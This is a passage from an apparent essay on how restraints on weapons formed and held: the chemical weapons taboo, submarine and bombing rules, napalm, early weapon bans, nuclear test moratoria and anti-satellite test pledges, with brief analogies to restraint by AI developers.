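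On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. A cylinder is not a projectile, so Germany could say that it had kept to the letter of the Declaration. It also argued that gas was no more cruel than blowing men to pieces with howitzers. Britain replied with chlorine that September, and by 1918 every major army on the Western Front was firing gas shells. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war.

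Richard Price argues in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) and in a 1997 book that the later taboo depended on this rule, even though the rule had failed badly. A genealogy, in the sense Price takes from Nietzsche and Foucault, traces how a moral rule formed through accidents and struggles for power, without assuming that anyone had a good reason for it at the start.

*Norms and Deterrence* (1996), by Price and Tannenwald, traces how the ban on gas developed. The delegates of 1899 accepted it because they thought it hardly mattered. In 1919 the Versailles treaty forbade Germany to make or import gas, citing the existing prohibition as the reason. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, which would have meant banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary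 of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban on first use anyway. He was ready to settle for less, but the other delegates accepted the full ban because they believed it repeated an old rule and would not stop anybody from preparing for gas warfare. The resulting treaty never took effect because France disliked its clauses on submarines and refused to ratify it. Diplomats then reused the gas clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whose preamble justifies the ban by noting that earlier treaties had already declared it.

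The chemical industry unintentionally contributed to the ban. In Britain and the United States, manufacturers who wanted tariffs and gas-warfare officers who wanted budgets issued frightening forecasts of what gas would do in the next war. The forecasts greatly exaggerated what gas could do at the time; troops can protect themselves against it better than against most modern weapons. But opponents of gas readily repeated the forecasts, which revived the demand for a ban.

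The texts support Price well because they cite their predecessors. His further claim, that governments would probably not have agreed on a ban in the 1920s without the 1899 Declaration, is a guess. Gas had injured about a million soldiers, and that might have led to a ban even without a precedent.

### Who was bound in 1939

The Geneva Protocol forbade the use of gas but allowed governments to make and store it. Its parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which left them free to use gas against colonies, insurgent groups and states that had not joined, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026). Britain, France and the Soviet Union added that they would stop being bound if an enemy or an enemy's ally broke the rule. Between the main European powers, the Protocol was therefore a legal promise not to use gas first.

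All the great powers except the United States and Japan ratified the Geneva Protocol before the Second World War, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both had signed it in 1925, but signing alone did not bind them. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service and its supporters campaigned against ratification. Senator David Reed complained that the Protocol would stop Americans from gassing "the next savage race" they fought and force them to use bayonets and shrapnel, which he considered less humane. The Senate blocked the treaty, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

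*Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* notes that American presidents abided by the Protocol anyway. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt publicly promised that the United States would not use gas first. Some lawyers argued that customary law already prohibited every country from using gas, but no treaty in force prohibited the United States from doing so. The American case is therefore the closest example in World War II of restraint before law.

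Japan was in a similar position, since it did not ratify the Protocol until 1970. It had joined the 1899 Declaration, which gave it some duty not to fire gas shells at other parties, but it called its invasion of China an "incident" and not a war. Wakabayashi reports in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* that the Japanese army secretly began making gas near Hiroshima in 1929 and later used it extensively in China. Wartime files describe mustard gas, chlorine and lewisite (which blisters the skin) at Shanghai, around Wuhan and elsewhere between 1937 and 1941. The best single piece of evidence is a report, described by The Japan Times (2019), in which a frontline gas battalion recorded firing blister and sneezing agents in 1939. Chinese army records cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII* allege at least 2,000 dead and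 35,000 injured. Japan destroyed most of its records after the surrender, and the Tokyo war crimes trials held nobody responsible for the gas.

### Why gas stayed off Europe's battlefields

Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers, so the restraint in Europe covered only combat. Within combat it was remarkably complete, given that armies observed few other limits. Historians usually give three reasons: each side had warned the other that it would retaliate, armies were not ready to fight with gas, and governments and the public found it abhorrent.

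There is good evidence that fear of retaliation discouraged the use of gas. Both sides kept large stocks available. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, Italy. The ship was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs in case Germany used gas first, and the leak killed dozens of people. Germany had nerve agents far more lethal than anything the Allies possessed, but Hitler's advisers wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. The governments that did use gas in this period used it against people who could not retaliate with gas. Italy sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. Japan gassed the Chinese but not American troops, and Roosevelt had threatened to retaliate.

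Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation helped deter the use of gas, but they ask why it deterred gas in particular. Each side also expected retaliation for firebombing cities and sinking merchant ships, yet this stopped neither practice. Price and Tannenwald argue that years of treaties and speeches had set gas apart, so using it seemed a bigger step than dropping more bombs. They also argue that the norm against gas was part of the reason armies entered the war unprepared to use it, since its disrepute and illegality had discouraged them from training with it or planning around it.

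Winston Churchill is the closest parallel here to Eisenhower, since he also wanted the weapon and resented the norm against it. In 1940 the British prepared to spray mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded. In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gassing German cities. He called the moral objection a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts, and asked that the study not go to "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". That last request is good evidence that he expected moral resistance, but the chiefs turned him down on practical grounds, mainly that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate.

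The Pacific is a better test of the norm, because by 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate. Price and Tannenwald judge that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, yet the United States never used it. It might have done so if the war had lasted longer. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas in 1945. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, explains his proposal as a conflict between norms. A commander who also feels bound to save his soldiers' lives may see breaking a taboo as the lesser wrong. What the state then does depends on whether other decision-makers and the public see the same conflict. This pressure differs from the self-interest that realists describe, and it may be more dangerous to a taboo, because the person who proposes breaking it can have a clear conscience.

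### Two limits that collapsed

Rules older than the submarine required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it, and get the crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines cannot do this easily because they are fragile on the surface, lose the advantage of surprise, and have no room for another crew. Germany gave up the rules in the First World War, and its decision to sink ships without warning from February 1917 helped bring the United States into the war.

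Governments then restated the rules more clearly in the London Protocol of 1936, which said that submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships and that a lifeboat on the open sea did not normally count as a place of safety. Germany joined that year, and nearly fifty states had accepted the protocol by 1939.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken it for an armed ship. The norm was still strong enough that Germany hid the breach by blaming the British and falsifying the submarine's log. Germany removed its restrictions one at a time over the following months. Britain made the rules harder to keep by arming merchant ships and telling them to radio the position of any submarine they saw. By August 1940 Germany had declared the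 waters around Britain open to attack without warning. The United States, which had gone to war over this practice in 1917, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, the commander of Germany's submarines, had broken the London Protocol, but they added nothing to his sentence for it because the British and American navies had done much the same.

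The limits on bombing had a weaker legal basis. An 1899 declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. A 1907 rule forbade attacks on undefended towns but left the meaning of "undefended" open to dispute. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules against bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. A disarmament conference in the early 1930s failed to agree on abolishing bombers.

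When war came in September 1939, Roosevelt asked both sides not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany all agreed. The German air force bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but in the west the restraint mostly held until May 1940, when Germany bombed the centre of Rotterdam and Britain began attacking industry in the Ruhr. In August German aircraft dropped bombs on London, probably by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and Germany began bombing London deliberately in September. Bombers were much less accurate than their commanders had believed. A British study of 1941 found that, of the crews who thought they had attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Because its bombers could hit nothing smaller than a city, Britain had to either stop bombing or attack cities, and in February 1942 it made the morale of German civilians an official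 target.

A ban on gas leaves little room for this kind of drift because it is obvious when an army has used mustard gas. A bomb that lands on a house near a factory may be a crime, an accident or the unlucky result of a lawful attack.

### Legro's comparison

Clarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the submarine rules were very clear. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro measured the strength of each norm before the war in three ways. *Specificity* is how precisely a rule defines what it allows and forbids. *Durability* is how long it has lasted and how well it has withstood violations. *Agreement*, which Legro calls concordance, is how widely governments endorse it in treaties and diplomacy. The submarine rules were strongest on these measures and the bombing rules weakest, with gas in between. If stronger norms restrain people more, governments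 should have respected the submarine rules longest. Instead, they respected the gas rule and abandoned the submarine rules almost at once.

Legro found that each armed service's beliefs about how to fight were a better predictor. Political leaders at war choose among plans their services have already prepared, and services prepare for the kind of war they believe in. Legro calls these beliefs *organisational culture* and looks for them in manuals, exercises and internal papers from before the war, so that the measure doesn't depend on the behaviour it is meant to explain.

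Britain's admirals built their navy around the battleship and gave little thought to using submarines against merchant ships, so they had little reason to break the rules on submarine warfare. Germany's submarine officers had trained to sink merchant ships and pressed their government to let them do it. The Royal Air Force was a separate service because of the theory that bombers could win a war by striking the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had prepared mainly to support the army. This helps to explain why Britain, whose government cared more about the law than Germany's did, was the first of the two to bomb the other's industrial cities. Neither country's army had much use for gas. German officers planned to win by moving quickly, and gas would have slowed their own troops as well as the enemy's.

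Self-interest alone also predicts some of these results. Britain lived on imports, so its merchant ships were the best target for submarines, and Germany had far fewer ships at sea for the British to sink. Legro's argument is more convincing on bombing, where the German air force held back in the first months of the war despite having no strong commitment to the rules.

Legro's account is also more compatible with Price's than it first appears. If armies neglected gas partly because it was disreputable, then the norm shaped military culture in the 1920s and 1930s, and that culture restrained the use of gas in the 1940s. The submarine rule was better written, but it never became part of the training of the officers who would have to obey it. If AI developers behave the same way, what a company's researchers have practised and built for years will predict its conduct better than the agreements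 it has signed.

### Napalm

Napalm is jellied petrol that sticks to what it burns. Louis Fieser, a Harvard chemist, created it in 1942, and for more than twenty years hardly anyone in the United States objected. Guillaume (2016), in *Napalm in US Bombing Doctrine and Practice, 1942-1975*, puts American use at about 14,000 tons in the Second World War, 32,000 tons in Korea and 388,000 tons in Indochina between 1963 and 1973.

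Protests against napalm began around 1966. Students refused to apply for jobs at Dow, which made it, and some universities kept the company's recruiters off campus. Dow stopped production in 1969. In 1972 a photograph of a burned girl running from a napalm strike by a South Vietnamese pilot was seen around the world. Fieser, who had won medals for inventing napalm, had his official biography rewritten without the word.

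The campaign for a ban had most of what theorists say a new norm needs, including norm entrepreneurs, shocking images, visible victims and a report by the UN secretary-general, but it ended in a compromise. Protocol III of a 1980 weapons convention restricts the use of incendiary weapons near civilians, with the strictest limits on those dropped from aircraft, but still allows armies to use them against soldiers in the open. The United States joined only in 2009, and reserved the right to use such weapons among civilians when it judges they would do less harm than the alternatives.

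The American military held a ceremony in 2001 to destroy its last napalm canisters. It then dropped a very similar weapon, the MK77, in Afghanistan and Iraq. Asked about the fighting at Tora Bora, General Tommy Franks said, "We're not using the old napalm". The change of name suggests that the stigma had attached to the word. Napalm use did fall enormously after Vietnam, but Guillaume attributes this both to the protests and to army officers, who had decided that devastating whole areas had lost them the support of the population and came to prefer weapons they could aim.

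Price's argument suggests one reason napalm fared differently from gas. When the protests began, armies had used napalm openly for two decades and no treaty named it, so campaigners had to condemn a weapon that was already normal. They also had trouble saying what to ban. Armies could have evaded a treaty that named napalm by changing the recipe, and diplomats could not agree on a definition of "incendiary weapon" because so many weapons start fires.

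### Do early rules help?

If Price is right about gas, campaigners should try to get even a weak rule written before a weapon or practice exists. Some of the record supports this. In 1868 nineteen governments agreed not to use explosive bullets against one another. Britain had insisted on that limit, which left it free to use the bullets in colonial wars. In the 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began producing bullets that expanded in the body without exploding. Critics said these broke the spirit of the 1868 agreement, and the Hague conference of 1899 banned them. Britain's delegate, Sir John Ardagh, protested that a wounded European would stop fighting but a "savage" would keep coming. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet.

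In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had made them a regular weapon. Sweden, Switzerland and the Red Cross had begun the campaign in the 1980s, when many governments thought the idea was science fiction. The campaigners had no victims of laser weapons to cite, so they used the example of the men blinded by gas in 1918. Early in 1995 two lasers capable of blinding people went on sale, which made the danger seem real. The American defence department cancelled its research and came to support a ban. Armies had not expected much from the weapon, which made it easier to give up.

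The ban on bombing from balloons is a counterexample. It came from the same conference as the gas and bullet bans, but delegates limited it to five years because they expected more accurate airships. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy were making progress in aviation and did not want to renew it. Britain, which had refused to join the original ban, now supported an extension because aircraft threatened its command of the sea. Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, concludes that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power, and bombing fits that pattern.

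The early limits on bombing did not protect the people of Hamburg or Tokyo, but defenders of early rules reply that they were useful later. The League of Nations invoked the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China, a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 in a case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a 1977 treaty finally gave civilians detailed protections against air attack. However, being cited decades later is a weak test of usefulness, because almost any rule could pass it. Early rules seem to help most where a practice has a clear boundary and nobody powerful depends on it yet. That period can be short, and it lasted about eight years for the balloon ban.

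### How governments answer for using gas

The two most serious breaches of the gas norm between 1918 and the 1990s that Price and Tannenwald discuss were Italy's in Ethiopia and Iraq's in the 1980s. (They leave out Japan's use of gas in China.) Neither country argued, as Germany had in 1915, that gas was no worse than other weapons. Italy said Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish population, but did not admit using gas until the last year of the war with Iran. Even then its leaders said they supported the general rule and had acted in self-defence. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans in 1988, "You are living on a civilized continent."

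Price takes these excuses as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger, since nobody would now defend gas on its merits. The excuses also show that the norm had not protected everyone. Its early texts covered only the states that had joined, and both violators invoked the idea that it applied to wars between civilised countries. Other governments did little about either breach. The League sanctioned Italy for the invasion rather than its use of gas, and lifted the sanctions within a year. Several Western governments kept helping Iraq.

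Public revulsion at chemical weapons is real, but some people overstate it. In the survey that Sukin and colleagues described for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a better chance of success did little to increase Americans' support for using chemical weapons. Blair, Chu and Schwartz, in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, used a method that lets people express an unpopular opinion without being identified as holding it. Respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and researchers compare the totals for lists with and without the sensitive statement. They found that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstate their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. So some people hide their views because they expect disapproval, which is how a taboo is supposed to work.

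In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. President Barack Obama, who had called chemical weapons a "red line" the year before, said that the world had set that line. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both the government and the rebels denied using gas and the outcry was widespread. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans possessing the weapons as well as using them, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

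That judgement came too early, because international investigators later found that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on several towns from 2014 and had used sarin again in 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigation. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. In 2021 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad's government denied every case until it fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to help inspectors find whatever chemical weapons were left.

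Other governments accused of using chemical weapons have also denied it. When a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English town of Salisbury in 2018, Russia denied involvement, and Britain's allies expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches. Russia denied it and accused Ukraine of using chemical weapons. Sudan's government denied a similar American accusation in 2025. Both governments had already joined the 1993 treaty, so they were denying that they had broken a law as well as a taboo. Denial is easy, and in Syria it did not stop the attacks, but it means that these governments have not encouraged others to treat gas as an ordinary weapon by openly defending its use.

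## Nuclear and anti-satellite tests

Limits on weapons tests are the closest military parallel to limits on how developers build AI models, because they forbid a step in developing a weapon, not its use in war. Nearly all the nuclear powers stopped nuclear test explosions in the 1990s, and since 2022 almost forty governments have promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, though no treaty in force required either. But the United States made both commitments when it had little left to learn from the tests, so a sceptic can say that it gave up nothing.

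### The halt of 1958

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with more than twice the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing. By early 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had collected signatures from more than 9,000 scientists opposing the tests, and parents were reading about radioactive strontium in milk.

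The Soviet Union announced a halt that March, just after finishing a series of tests. In August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if treaty talks began, and the United States and Britain kept testing until the talks opened at the end of October. All three governments rushed to test what they could before stopping, and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 explosions for the year. After a last Soviet test on 3 November, none of the three tested for almost three years, although they had signed nothing and each had said only that it would hold off for now.

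The Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy to resume testing. Both refused, largely because neither wanted his country to be blamed for testing first. Meanwhile, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran about 35 experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower had approved them on the view that anything so small was not a test, and the public learned of them only in the 1980s.

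The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961, at the height of a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It blamed Western hostility and tests by France, which had never joined the halt. It carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest ever, which the UN General Assembly had asked it not to conduct. That many tests can't be arranged in a few days, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed testing within about two weeks, and in 1962 countries carried out 178 tests worldwide, the most in any year. Kennedy concluded that he should not accept another halt without inspections.

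The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections; the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three at most. The treaty removed most of the fallout, which was what the public had objected to, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground and conducted nearly 1,200 more tests after 1963. This is a particularly clear example of the permissive effect that Tannenwald describes.

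France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the World Court in 1973, and France then announced that it would move its tests underground. The court ruled in 1974 that this public announcement was legally binding. A government's promise can therefore bind it without a treaty, but only if the government intended to be legally bound, and most governments that make such promises deliberately avoid saying so.

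### A treaty that never took effect

Mikhail Gorbachev tried another halt in August 1985, this time alone. The Soviet Union conducted no tests in 1986 while the United States conducted 14, and in 1987 the Soviets resumed testing, with 23 tests that year. In 1989 people living near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, began mass protests led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, and no tests took place there after that year. The last Soviet test anywhere was in October 1990. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt on a reluctant President Bush, and President Clinton later extended it. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too.

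Negotiators began work on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1994. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that China and France strained the talks by announcing that they needed some final tests. France planned eight in the South Pacific. Rioters in Tahiti burned the airport, shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and France stopped after six. China made its last test in July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature.

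The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five oldest nuclear powers all take this to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty has 188 signatures, but it can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The US Senate voted it down in 1999.

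Testing nearly stopped anyway. These totals come from adding up the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's tally:

| Period | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | Britain | France | China | India, Pakistan, North Korea | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 194 | 83 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 298 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961–1963 | 153 | 138 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 299 |
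| 1964 to September 1996 | 683 | 494 | 22 | 201 | 45 | 1 | 1,446 |
| Since the treaty opened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,030 | 715 | 45 | 210 | 45 | 11 | 2,056 |

The five countries that carried out 2,045 nuclear test explosions have made no confirmed test since 1996. This is close to restraint before law, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect. But many lawyers hold that a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose in the meantime, which would cover the United States and China. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the test-ban treaty.

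### Detecting a test

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The explosion therefore sends out strong compression waves and comparatively weak shear and surface waves, and seismologists use this difference to tell explosions from earthquakes. They locate the site by comparing when the waves reached different stations. To prove that an explosion was nuclear, they need to detect radioactive gas, usually xenon, which may take weeks to seep out of the ground and sometimes never escapes.

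The treaty's organisation runs a worldwide network for this purpose, although the treaty is not in force. The network also includes underwater microphones and instruments that detect very low-pitched sounds in the air. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was weaker than a thousand tonnes of TNT, yet more than twenty of the network's seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected xenon.

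Very small tests are harder to detect. India announced two on 13 May 1998 that outside seismologists could not find in their records. In 1959 American physicists had worked out that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. The possibility of *decoupling*, as this is called, made it harder to agree on a treaty that relied on seismometers. The American nuclear weapons agency is still working to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, and set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada for this purpose on 30 September 2026 (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to secret tests that the United States accuses China of conducting. Inspectors could often determine whether a test took place by visiting the suspected site, but the treaty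 provides for inspections only once it is in force.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, after hiding its preparations from American satellites, and Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned both countries. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions, but Washington had lifted most of its sanctions by the end of 2001, when it needed help in Afghanistan. India argued that it had dangerous neighbours and that the rules amounted to "nuclear apartheid", because they let five countries keep what they had learned from testing but barred others from catching up. Both countries then promised not to test again and have kept the promise.

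The Indian tests also removed a legal restraint on the United States, because Congress had barred American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. The United States still did not resume testing.

North Korea, the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century, carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. The Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each test, with China and Russia voting in favour. These sanctions were much heavier than any penalty for using poison gas in the 1980s, though they were also a response to North Korea's missile launches and its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea kept testing despite them. In 2018 Kim Jong Un announced a halt, saying his weapons were finished and needed no more tests. He said in 2020 that he no longer felt bound by the halt, but North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since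 2017.

### Threats and accusations since 2023

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023. President Putin said he was mirroring the United States, which had never ratified it, and his government promised not to conduct a nuclear test unless the United States did.

Two years later, on 30 October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary left the matter unclear. The energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve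 a nuclear explosion. Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China says it has kept to its testing moratorium. The Arms Control Association describes the seismic data from the day of the alleged test as inconclusive and notes that nobody has independently confirmed this accusation or a similar one against Russia. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October the United States was pushing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites. The Association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that month that no state was openly violating the treaty.

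The phrase "on an equal basis" is worrying for the norm because it makes American restraint depend on whether other countries are conducting tests too small to detect reliably. An unproven suspicion would be enough to justify a test. But each of these governments has presented testing as a response to another country's test, and none has claimed that testing first would be acceptable.

### Destroying satellites

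Missiles have destroyed orbiting satellites in five tests. The United States carried out tests in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. The fragments keep circling the Earth at several kilometres a second, and a piece one centimetre wide can wreck another satellite.

China's test was the dirtiest because it hit its target about 865 kilometres up, where hardly any air drags the fragments down. It made more than 3,500 trackable pieces. In June of that year NASA had to move its Terra satellite to avoid a 7 percent chance of hitting one. CelesTrak's *Chinese ASAT Test* describes a forecast, based on the fragments catalogued by October 2007, that 79 percent would still be in orbit after a century. The fragments seem to be coming down somewhat faster than forecast, but more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Focus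 Issue*.

Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites in a missile test on 15 November 2021. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces that day. The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules. The station had to move to avoid debris from the test in June 2022.

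The testing governments have usually claimed their debris was harmless. The United States said in 2008 that it was protecting people on the ground from a falling satellite's toxic fuel. Its target was low, and the roughly 175 trackable pieces soon burned up. India stressed that it had also aimed low, and Russia's foreign ministry said Russia's test debris threatened nobody. These excuses suggest that governments already saw long-lived debris as something to apologise for, although none of them faced more than criticism.

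In April 2022 the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies straight up to its target without going into orbit first. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how American diplomats, after years of unproductive arguments over which objects count as space weapons, began to name irresponsible behaviour instead. Destructive missile tests were a good choice for a norm because everyone can recognise when a missile has blown up a satellite. A ban on weapons in orbit is harder to define, because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it.

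Canada joined in May 2022, followed by New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). That December, 155 countries voted for the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a non-binding resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. Nine voted against, including Russia and China, and nine abstained, including India. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the pledge, and 54 companies had signed a statement supporting it.

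The other three countries that have destroyed satellites, whose participation matters most, have not joined. Many of the countries that did join could not have carried out a test, and Austria said when it joined that it had "never developed any capacities to do so" (*Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*). A few members, such as Japan, do have missile interceptors that might be adapted. Russia and China say they want a treaty against weapons in orbit. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* observes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

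### Promises that cost little

The United States gave up little by making its pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and the Secure World Foundation, which supports the pledge, said at the time that it made official what had been implicit policy since then, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The United States also depends on satellites more than its rivals do, so it loses more from debris. It still has interceptors built to hit warheads in flight, and these can hit satellites more easily, because satellites follow predictable paths and carry no decoys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a government can therefore learn what it needs from missile-defence tests and simulations, without hitting a satellite.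 The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the pledge's wording also allows practice shots at simulated targets.

Events in 2026 have bypassed the pledge without breaking it. The United States disclosed in September that it has weapons in orbit. In October China fired an interceptor from a satellite, reportedly at a missile launched from Earth. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes anonymous sources who say the test left no dangerous debris. Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said in December that his country had long held back from developing space weapons in the hope that others would do the same. In *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026), he adds that "it just becomes irresponsible for us not to do what we need to do". The pledge's supporters had called testing "irresponsible". The seven proposals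 the United States made to a UN group on space security in July did not mention the pledge.

The nuclear halt also began with countries that had finished testing. The United States has data from 1,030 explosions and spends heavily on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that renewed American tests would prompt other countries to test and let them catch up. These reasons alone would make a purely selfish American government want the halt to continue, though a purely selfish Indian government might not. India has conducted three tests, and K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who helped prepare the 1998 tests, said in 2009 that its hydrogen bomb had failed. Officials disputed this, but India has an obvious technical reason to test again and has never signed the test-ban treaty, yet it hasn't tested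 again. It probably fears losing the nuclear trade that other governments opened to it in 2008. That is a prudent motive, but India has it because those governments object to testing.

A state's pledge to stop testing after it has what it needs is poor evidence that it accepts a norm, but the pledge can still start one. A norm has formed if the standard later restrains a state that has not finished testing. By that measure, the halt in nuclear testing has become a norm. The anti-satellite pledge has not, although there is a milder norm against creating debris. AI companies could face India's complaint too. If a frontier developer gave up a risky training method only after using it to build the best model on the market, its competitors would have good reason to resent being asked to follow.

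When tests can be detected within minutes, a government that tests has to expect blame, and one that holds back can see that its rivals are holding back too. But a government willing to take the blame can still test. The Soviet Union announced its return to testing in 1961, and North Korea boasted of its explosions. Monitoring explosions also gave little warning of the preparations for the 1961 and 1998 tests.

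The restraint on nuclear testing does fairly well on the four questions. India gave up tests it could have used, and so perhaps did China, which stopped after 45. Breaches brought condemnation and sanctions, and the accusations of 2026 brought a denial. The restraint has outlasted most other nuclear arms control, though no major power has yet had to forgo a test it thought essential. It is weakest on moral reasons. People called the fallout of the 1950s wrong, but since testing moved underground, officials have mostly talked about advantage and reciprocity. "Taboo" is too strong a word, because Trump could propose new tests without losing much standing.

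The evidence from anti-satellite tests is weaker. The United States gave up little of military value with its pledge, and its officials cited both responsibility and the safety of their own satellites. No country that made the pledge has broken it, so nobody knows how the others would respond to a violation. Nobody has destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021, but five years is a short time for something this rare. More than 21 years passed between the first American test and the Chinese one without any such pledge. For part of that time, American testing was restricted by a law Congress passed in 1985, which barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them. A year later, President Reagan was threatening to veto a bill that kept the ban.

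## Limits that biologists set for themselves

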